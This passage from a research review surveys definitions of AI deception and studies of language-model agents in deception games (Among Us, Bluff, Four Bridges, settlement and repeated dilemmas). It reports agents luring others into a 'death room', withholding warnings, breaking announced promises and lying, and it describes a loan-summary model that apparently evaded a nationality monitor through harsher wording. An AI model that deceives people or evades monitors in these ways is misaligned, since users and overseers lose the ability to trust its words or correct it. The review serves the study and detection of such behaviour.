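The other method, shielding, keeps the arrow. It tests each new policy for deception in every possible state of the game and adopts the policy only if it passes. With shielding, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues describe the games as toy examples, and the target in them never changes its policy. The check also needs a complete causal model, which nobody has for a conversation between a person and a language model.

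### Signals and their effects

Functional definitions leave out the deceiver's mind and ask what its signals do. *AI Deception*, the 2025 survey, takes this approach from research on animal signals. Its formal definition calls a signal deceptive if

- the receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so,
- the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and
- the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's.

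The last condition again depends on the signaller's beliefs. The survey also gives a version that does not, in which signals must systematically cause false beliefs, change the receiver's behaviour and benefit the signaller.

Language models also produce accidental falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The survey counts a falsehood as deception only if it becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what receivers believe and do. A model that invents a reference because it can't look up the real one has made an error. If it consistently invents references where they win users' trust, the survey counts this as deception.

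*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception only by its effect on the audience. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener further from the beliefs she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people normally apply to one another.

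In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) first sets a minimal condition for being able to deceive. According to Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, the condition is that a system behaves in ways that cause false beliefs or prevent true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. A system has a goal in this sense if attributing the goal to it helps to explain or predict its behaviour. Dung then compares deceptive systems on further dimensions, such as their skill and how much they know about their circumstances.

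### Belief-like and desire-like states

Thormann objects that Tarsney's and Dung's definitions, if extended to strategic deception, would not distinguish it from error. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John mocks her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates this, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Showing him the phone moves him away from what he would believe with full information, and his false belief serves her goal of not being mocked. By either definition she has deceived him, although she believes it is Tuesday too.

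A language model can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its training text includes forum posts falsely claiming that there is a seahorse emoji. The model has learned the claim as fact, repeats it to a user and links to one of the posts. If the model aims to please users, and a convincing source helps, this too meets both definitions. Thormann points out that neither Tarsney nor Dung offers a definition of strategic deception, and that Dung agrees beliefs matter more in systems that have them.

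Thormann proposes a middle way using g-beliefs and g-desires (g for "generalized"), states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q together cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must be separable, so that changing one while keeping the other fixed can change the behaviour. They must also exist because they have this effect, whether through design, training or selection. A state can have this function and fail to perform it, so g-beliefs can be false.

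Even a thermostat qualifies, because it has one state for the measured temperature and another for the target temperature, and its behaviour depends on both. An animal's warning call may not qualify if it always triggers the same flight response, because a single state then represents both the information that a predator is near and the instruction to flee.

An agent strategically deceives a target about p if

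1. its behaviour causes the target to g-believe p, which is false, or prevents the target from g-believing ¬p,
2. it g-believes ¬p, and
3. the behaviour results from its g-desire that the target g-believe p (or not g-believe ¬p) and its g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

The last condition requires a nested belief, so a thermostat can't deceive anyone. The man who vouches for a bridge he knows nothing about doesn't meet this definition either, because he has no belief that the bridge is unsafe.

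Thormann argues that systems meeting this definition are especially dangerous because they can adapt a deception to each listener. Tarsney answers that a system able to talk its operators into something harmful is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Thormann agrees, but expects the narrower definition to give fewer false alarms.

An agent might also adapt its words by predicting what the listener will do, without representing what the listener believes. Such an agent would meet the 2023 definition by Ward and colleagues, which concerns the target's decision, but perhaps not Thormann's. The difference may be small in practice because g-beliefs are defined by how they guide behaviour. An agent that predicted a guard's reactions well enough across many situations might in effect be tracking his g-beliefs.

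Researchers don't yet know whether language models have the states Thormann describes. They look for them with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Some probes can classify the statement a model is processing as true or false, but they may be detecting something else, such as whether the statement is socially acceptable. Thormann cites work by Yang and colleagues in which the internal patterns for true and false statements swapped in the final layers when models were instructed to lie. Replacing this activity with activity from an honest run made the models answer honestly.

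Zhu and colleagues found that models also represent what characters in a story believe, but Thormann finds too little evidence that they represent how their own answers affect a listener's beliefs. The proposed test is to train a probe to recognise when someone acquires a false belief, then check whether it responds at the end of a deceptive answer and whether disrupting the activity it detects makes the model worse at deceiving.

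### Comparing the definitions

The table applies the definitions to four cases. The mimic is an opossum that plays dead near a predator. In the last case, the museum thief truthfully tells the guard that she has come to look at the alarm, and he concludes that she doesn't intend to take anything.

| Case | Ward and colleagues, 2023 | *AI Deception* | Tarsney | Dung | Thormann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
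| Opossum playing dead | no, if it is a reflex | depends on the version | not covered | yes | no |
| Mary's wrong date | depends on what else she would have done | no | yes | yes | no |
| Seahorse emoji | no, if the facts would change the answer | no, if the model believes it | yes | yes, if it serves a goal | no |
| Thief's true statement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An opossum with a fixed reflex would play dead even if the predator were about to leave, so it has no intention under the test used by Ward and colleagues. Yet natural selection would have produced a different reflex if this one had not worked. Similarly, a trained language model may give the same answer whatever the listener is about to do, although different training would have produced a different answer. The test's result can therefore depend on whether researchers compare different inputs to one model or compare different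 training runs.

Whether Mary counts as deceiving John depends on how much of her behaviour the causal game includes. Suppose she would have shown him the phone even if she had known it was Monday. If showing the phone is her only decision in the game, she does not count as believing it is Tuesday, so she counts as deceiving him. If the game also includes her hurrying to a Tuesday seminar, her behaviour reflects her belief, and she no longer counts as deceiving him. The formal definition in *AI Deception* rules out deception more simply, because John ends up believing what she believes, but it does so by referring to her beliefs.

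All the definitions count the thief's true statement as deception, but a detector that looks for statements the model represents as false would miss it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which applies the account by Ward and colleagues to algorithms, also counts technically true but misleading outputs and strategic omissions. To represent a hidden goal in a causal game, however, researchers have to include it as a variable, like the type of the AI system in the shutdown game. They can therefore test only for goals they have already thought of.

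### Labelling examples for a detector

Researchers need examples of deception and honesty to test a deception detector. In 2025, Lewis Smith and two colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacked suitable examples, because labelling them requires deciding what a model believes and wants.

A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is more likely. Smith and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically.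 It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

Models may also be roleplaying. In an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody, so it is unclear whether Gemini's assurance should count as deception. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, add that researchers apply the idea of roleplay inconsistently, and that it is unclear what different versions of the idea predict.

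A prompt can change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. Telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked with the MASK characters. The researchers conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. An evaluator who assumed that Gemini still knew its real identity would have labelled the statement a lie.

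Beliefs are easier to infer when an observer knows what an agent wants. Someone who knows that a dog is hungry can learn from its movements where it thinks the food is. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so several combinations of the two may explain the same answer. In an ordinary conversation, the model also takes no actions that could contradict its words.

Smith and colleagues examine several ways to identify deception. Looking for statements that the model believes are false still requires knowing its beliefs. A written chain of reasoning can show that a model is being deceptive when it states a plan to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases may be detecting the written plan rather than the deception itself. Researchers can train a model to hold a false belief, but they then have to check whether it does. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents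 that use tools, whose actions may contradict what they say.

Better access to a model's internals may not be enough either. Angelou and Smith (2025) argue in *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* that researchers would still need to work out how a model's internal variables relate to states such as an intention to deceive.

Researchers now use different rules to label deception. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, ignores intent because auditors can't determine it from a transcript. It counts a significant claim as deceptive if it conflicts with the auditors' reference material or goes beyond what that material supports. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measures deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately and counts a case as deception only if both are present. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) doesn't count ordinary errors as deception unless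 there is evidence of an attempt to mislead.

If the seahorse answer mattered to the user, an auditor following *ASSERT* would label it deception, while one following *Confidently Deceptive* would label it an ordinary error. Two published deception rates may therefore differ because of the labelling rules rather than the models.

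## What language-model agents do in deception games

Published deception rates depend on the rules for labelling deception, so the most informative studies of language-model agents count different kinds of deceptive act separately. Several studies from 2026 use categories close to lying, withholding information, and misleading without a false statement. They differ in whether the game requires deception or lets the agent choose whether to deceive.

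### Assigned and chosen deception

*Among Us* is a party game similar to Werewolf. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks around a map, and the rest are impostors, who try to kill crewmates without getting caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players talk and then vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of one language model play a text version. The rules give impostors their hidden goal, so these games can show how a model deceives but not whether it would choose to.

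In the card game Bluff, no player is assigned the role of deceiver, but false claims are a normal part of play. A player puts cards face down and announces their rank, and the opponent accepts or challenges the claim. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses Bluff and four other settings to find the point in a model's reasoning where it commits to deceiving.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to deceive. Four agents each pick one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the other is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents who share a food room score 1 each, and agents in larger groups score 0. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is deadly, and in the basic version the others don't know that any agent has this information. The informed agent is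 told to maximise its score, and its instructions don't mention deception.

Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), compares two further settings. In the first, five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round they write a private plan, announce a move and then make one. In the second, four agents gather food and water for a shared settlement. Each has a private one-sentence goal and may send messages or stay silent. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a workshop paper by Shi and colleagues, also covers repeated games.

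| Game | What an agent can hide | Models | Amount of play | How researchers labelled acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Among Us* | That it is an impostor | Llama 3.2 | 1,100 games | Gemini labelled each utterance |
| Bluff | Its cards | Three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B | 5,000 reasoning traces per model | A rule compared cards with claims |
| Four Bridges | Which room is deadly | Eight, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 | 392 games, and 392 for each of two variations | Three models labelled messages, and fixed rules combined the labels with the game record |
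| Repeated games | What it plans to do | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick | 2,520 trials of ten rounds | Rules compared plan, announcement and move |
| Settlement | Its goal and what it has seen | GPT-5.4 | 150 trials of ten rounds | Rules checked messages, and a model judged plans |

Only *Among Us* and the settlement involve a hidden top-level goal. In Four Bridges everyone wants points, and the informed agent hides what it knows.

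Even in Four Bridges, the instructions may have encouraged secrecy by describing the informed agent's knowledge as private and visible only to that agent. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in its private notes that revealing what it knew "could be risky/against rules". Instructions that explicitly allowed the agent to share its knowledge would help show whether it keeps quiet by choice or because it thinks the rules require it.

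### Lies, silence and suggestions

In the basic version of Four Bridges, 73% of informed agents acted deceptively by the researchers' definition, but almost none told an outright lie.

| What the informed agent did | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warned the others, hinted at the danger or steered them away | 80 | 20% |
| Lured: proposed the death room to another agent | 159 | 41% |
| Withheld: gave no warning, or endorsed another agent's plan that sent someone there | 122 | 31% |
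| Bluffed: offered to take the death room, then went elsewhere | 3 | 1% |
| Misled: made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge | 1 | 0.3% |
| Mixed honest and deceptive acts | 27 | 7% |

As the informed agent, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in all of theirs. The two Claude models mostly lured, and Grok mostly withheld information. The count of outright lies is a minimum, because the rules can classify a game with both a lie and a lure as luring. For example, in one game from a variation, Claude Fable 5 named the wrong room as deadly, but the rules classified the game as luring.

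Luring does not fit neatly into the definitions of Sakama and colleagues. "You take the east room" is a proposal, so it is neither true nor false and can't be a lie. The agent withholds the fact that the room is deadly, but it also proposes that the target go there. The target may not form a false belief about the room, since it knows that one of the four is deadly and can still think the chance is one in four. Its mistake is to think that the proposer knows as little as it does. In one game, Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to one agent and afterwards wrote "Tough luck on the draw" to another, as if it had known no more than they did. Christian's deception planner comes closer to describing this, since it starts from what the target must do.

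Casey and colleagues count withholding information as deception because their definition includes leaving someone uninformed. Critics who distinguish ignorance from false belief would exclude many of these games. The researchers report each category separately, so readers can apply a narrower definition.

Agents playing *Among Us* also mostly made suggestions. Milkowski and Weninger sorted 34,882 utterances using categories from speech-act theory, and 98% were directives, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Representatives, which are statements of fact, made up 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates'. On these figures, a logic of false assertions would apply to very little of what impostors said. But each utterance had only one label, and a suggestion can contain an accusation. The labels were also unstable. When Gemini labelled the utterances three times, all three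 labels matched for only 41% of them.

Milkowski and Weninger then divided deceptive speech into falsification, concealment and equivocation, which is vague language that misleads while remaining technically true. They report 91.2% equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% concealment, with the rest unclassifiable. These figures are weak evidence that impostors prefer vagueness to lying, because Gemini labelled crewmates' utterances too and the published categories include none for honest speech. Their example of equivocation is a player saying they were near a room but "didn't really see what happened", which an honest crewmate could also say. Because the figures include crewmates' speech, falsehoods may make up more than 2.2% of what impostors said.

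None of these studies gives a clear rate for half-truths. The equivocation label covers both half-truths and vague remarks that mislead nobody. Four Bridges has no category for a true statement that leads to a false conclusion. Measuring half-truths would require a record of what each target concluded.

### Planned silence

An agent-round in the settlement is one agent's turn in one round. Shi checked each message against what its sender had seen, and a model judged whether the sender's private plan had already described the deception. Planned deception includes cases where an agent planned to withhold information and then stayed silent.

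| Agents' goals | Messages labelled deceptive | Agent-rounds with planned deception | Share of these with no deceptive message | Agent-rounds with unplanned deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All want the settlement to survive | 28.7% | 4.8% | 61% | 20.1% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 10.2% | 85% | 12.2% |
| All want the most resources | 21.7% | 24.7% | 93% | 6.2% |

Competitive agents plan deception about five times as often as cooperative ones, but their messages appear more honest. Multiplying the columns shows that agents planned a deception and sent a deceptive message in between 1.5% and 1.9% of agent-rounds, whatever their goals. The difference lies in planned deception without a deceptive message, which rose from 2.9% of agent-rounds among cooperative agents to 22.9% among competitive ones.

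The rate for messages, too, includes claims that are not lies. A claim counts as fabricated if the sender did not personally observe what it describes, so the rate includes accurate reports passed on from other agents and guesses made to fill gaps. Shi suggests that much of the cooperative agents' fabrication is such guesswork, which the traditional definition of deception would exclude.

A measure that labels only messages, such as the *Among Us* labels, misses an agent that says nothing. The repeated games can't reveal strategic silence because every agent has to make an announcement. Four Bridges detects silence by combining the messages with a record of what the informed agent knew, but its rules don't establish why an agent was silent. Grok 4.6, which withheld information most often, was also the slowest model and typically acted only four times per game. Slowness is unlikely to be the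 whole explanation, since Grok had time to tell many lies in another version of the game.

### When a model commits to deceiving

In the repeated games, agents had to make announcements, and planned deception took the form of false promises. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split the bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 acted against 97% of its announcements in this game, and in nearly all of these cases the announcement differed from its private plan.

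In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, an agent lies about its intention if it announces one move while intending another and wants to be believed, but not if it announces its real plan and later changes its mind. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements. Mostly it had changed its mind, and only 4.5% of the broken announcements contradicted its written plan. These figures concern stated plans, which may not match the process that produces a model's choice.

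Shi also gave nine models announcements that the experimenters had chosen, and the models departed from them 57% of the time. Most of their written reasoning did not acknowledge these departures. This is weak evidence about lying, because the models had not made those promises themselves.

Merrill and Srivastava look for commitment inside the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They keep the first k sentences, have the model complete the rest 50 times, and count how often it ends by deceiving:

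p(k) = (number of deceptive completions) / 50

The change made by sentence k is

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

The model counts as committing to deception at sentence k if Δ(k), the increase in the share of deceptive completions from before the sentence to after it, is above 0.3. For example, if 10 of 50 completions are deceptive before the sentence and 30 of 50 are deceptive after it, Δ(k) is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The threshold is about three times the sampling error.

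| Model playing Bluff | Deceptive traces with a sharp commitment | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 38.6% | 73% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44.4% | 67% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1% | 55% |

When a sentence in the reasoning marked a sharp commitment, it usually came in the second half. Such a commitment resembles an intention in a BDI agent, a chosen course that the agent tends to keep to. But most deceptive traces contained no such sentence. In those traces, the model may have been likely to deceive from the start, or the probability of deception may have risen gradually.

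A small set of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, also affected these commitments. Replacing their activity with activity from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence less likely. When the heads were chosen using Bluff alone, this replacement reduced the sentence's probability by 31% to 77% in the other four settings. This suggests that the same parts of a model contribute to different kinds of deceptive act. The result is not yet evidence that the models intend to cause a false belief, because the labels depend only on the outcome. In a maze setting, for example, any advice that is not on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

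### Whether deceiving improved results

Milkowski and Weninger found no reliable link between any kind of deceptive speech and winning. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, and they interpret this rise as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings and therefore more utterances of every kind.

In Four Bridges, deception brought the frontier models little visible benefit. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of games, and the rate was similar whether it behaved honestly or deceptively. Even when it openly named the death room, someone entered that room in 81% of games.

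Agents that voiced doubts about an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. This resembles the "unintended deception" that Sarkadi and colleagues describe, in which a sceptic is worse off for distrusting an honest answer. The comparison doesn't prove that doubt caused the bad choices, but few of the doubters had already been assigned the death room when the warning came.

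Honesty lowered the informed agent's score more when the other agents believed what it said. In a further experiment, Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B as the others. They made Qwen more honest by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. At the strongest setting, deception fell from 86% of games to none, and none of the Gemma agents entered the death room. Qwen's average score fell from 1.80 to 1.27 because it had a food room to itself in 27% of games, down from 80%. Part of the loss may have occurred because Gemma was fast enough to act on a warning before Qwen had secured a room.

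Agents can break promises often without successfully deceiving one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of GPT-5.2 agents kept announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, but they rated their trust in one another at only about 1 out of 5. They earned an average of 2.00, which is the payoff in the equilibrium where everyone orders the expensive meal. Their announcements resembled the messages that rational opponents ignore in Crawford's equilibrium.

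In mixed groups, a lone Llama 4 Maverick agent among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi attributes the gap to Llama treating announcements as a way to coordinate. But a diner who orders the expensive meal gains at the others' expense whatever it announced. To measure the benefit of the false promises themselves, researchers would need to run the same groups without announcements.

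### Whether agents prefer withholding to lying

Under the maxims of Sakama and colleagues, dishonest agents should not lie if withholding information would achieve the same objective. Behavior in the basic version of Four Bridges appears to fit this rule. Agents withheld information in 122 games, and one game was classified as an outright lie. Competitive agents in the settlement also relied mostly on silence.

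This does not establish a preference. In the basic version, the others don't know that anyone is informed, so they have little reason to ask, and a lie would seldom gain more than silence. A proper test would let agents either lie or stay silent, and would vary how much more they gained by lying.

In a variation that comes closer to such a test, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, but didn't identify that agent. The others then seemed to press for the information more often, which made it harder for the informed agent to keep quiet. Deception fell in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games with outright lies rose from 1 to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. In 39 of the 42 games, the informed agent denied having the information.

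Most models therefore became more honest when it was difficult to stay silent, while Grok often lied. Grok's behaviour still fits the maxims, which allow a lie when nothing milder will achieve the objective. The luring in the basic version is harder to reconcile with them. Agents that lured others did about as well as agents that withheld information, so steering someone into the death room seems to have been unnecessary, though the agents could not be sure of this beforehand.

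### The chance and cost of exposure

Under the expected-value rule, an agent should deceive less when exposure becomes more likely or carries a larger penalty. None of these studies varies the penalty. Telling everyone that someone is informed makes exposure more likely, and deception fell, as the rule predicts. But the announcement also prompts direct questions and makes warnings more credible. After an honest informed agent's warning, someone entered the death room in 1 of 229 games with the announcement, compared with 88% of such games in the basic version. Any of these changes could explain the fall in deception.

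In another variation, Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5 changed much, deceiving in 76% of games instead of 100%. The variation made deception more harmful to the target but not to the deceiver, so it tests concern for others more than caution.

Agents in the settlement may have been cautious, deceiving more often in private messages, which fewer agents can contradict. Among competitive agents, 44% of private messages were deceptive, compared with 16% of public ones, and private messages were also more deceptive under the other goals. However, competitive agents sent only 87 private messages, and the labels have the same problem with guesses and second-hand reports.

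In the repeated games, every broken promise is revealed at the end of the round, and the same agents then play again. Some models broke fewer promises after this exposure. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the next round, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its own in every one of the ten rounds. When the two models played together, both began by promising the cheap meal, which is the cooperative choice, and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were still ordering the expensive meal but announcing it truthfully.

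Bluff could provide a more direct test. Under the usual rules, a player caught bluffing has to pick up the pile of cards, so being caught is worse when the pile is larger. But Merrill and Srivastava kept one honest and one deceptive trace from each game position they used, so half of the traces are deceptive whatever the size of the pile. An unfiltered sample of moves would show whether models bluff less as the pile grows.
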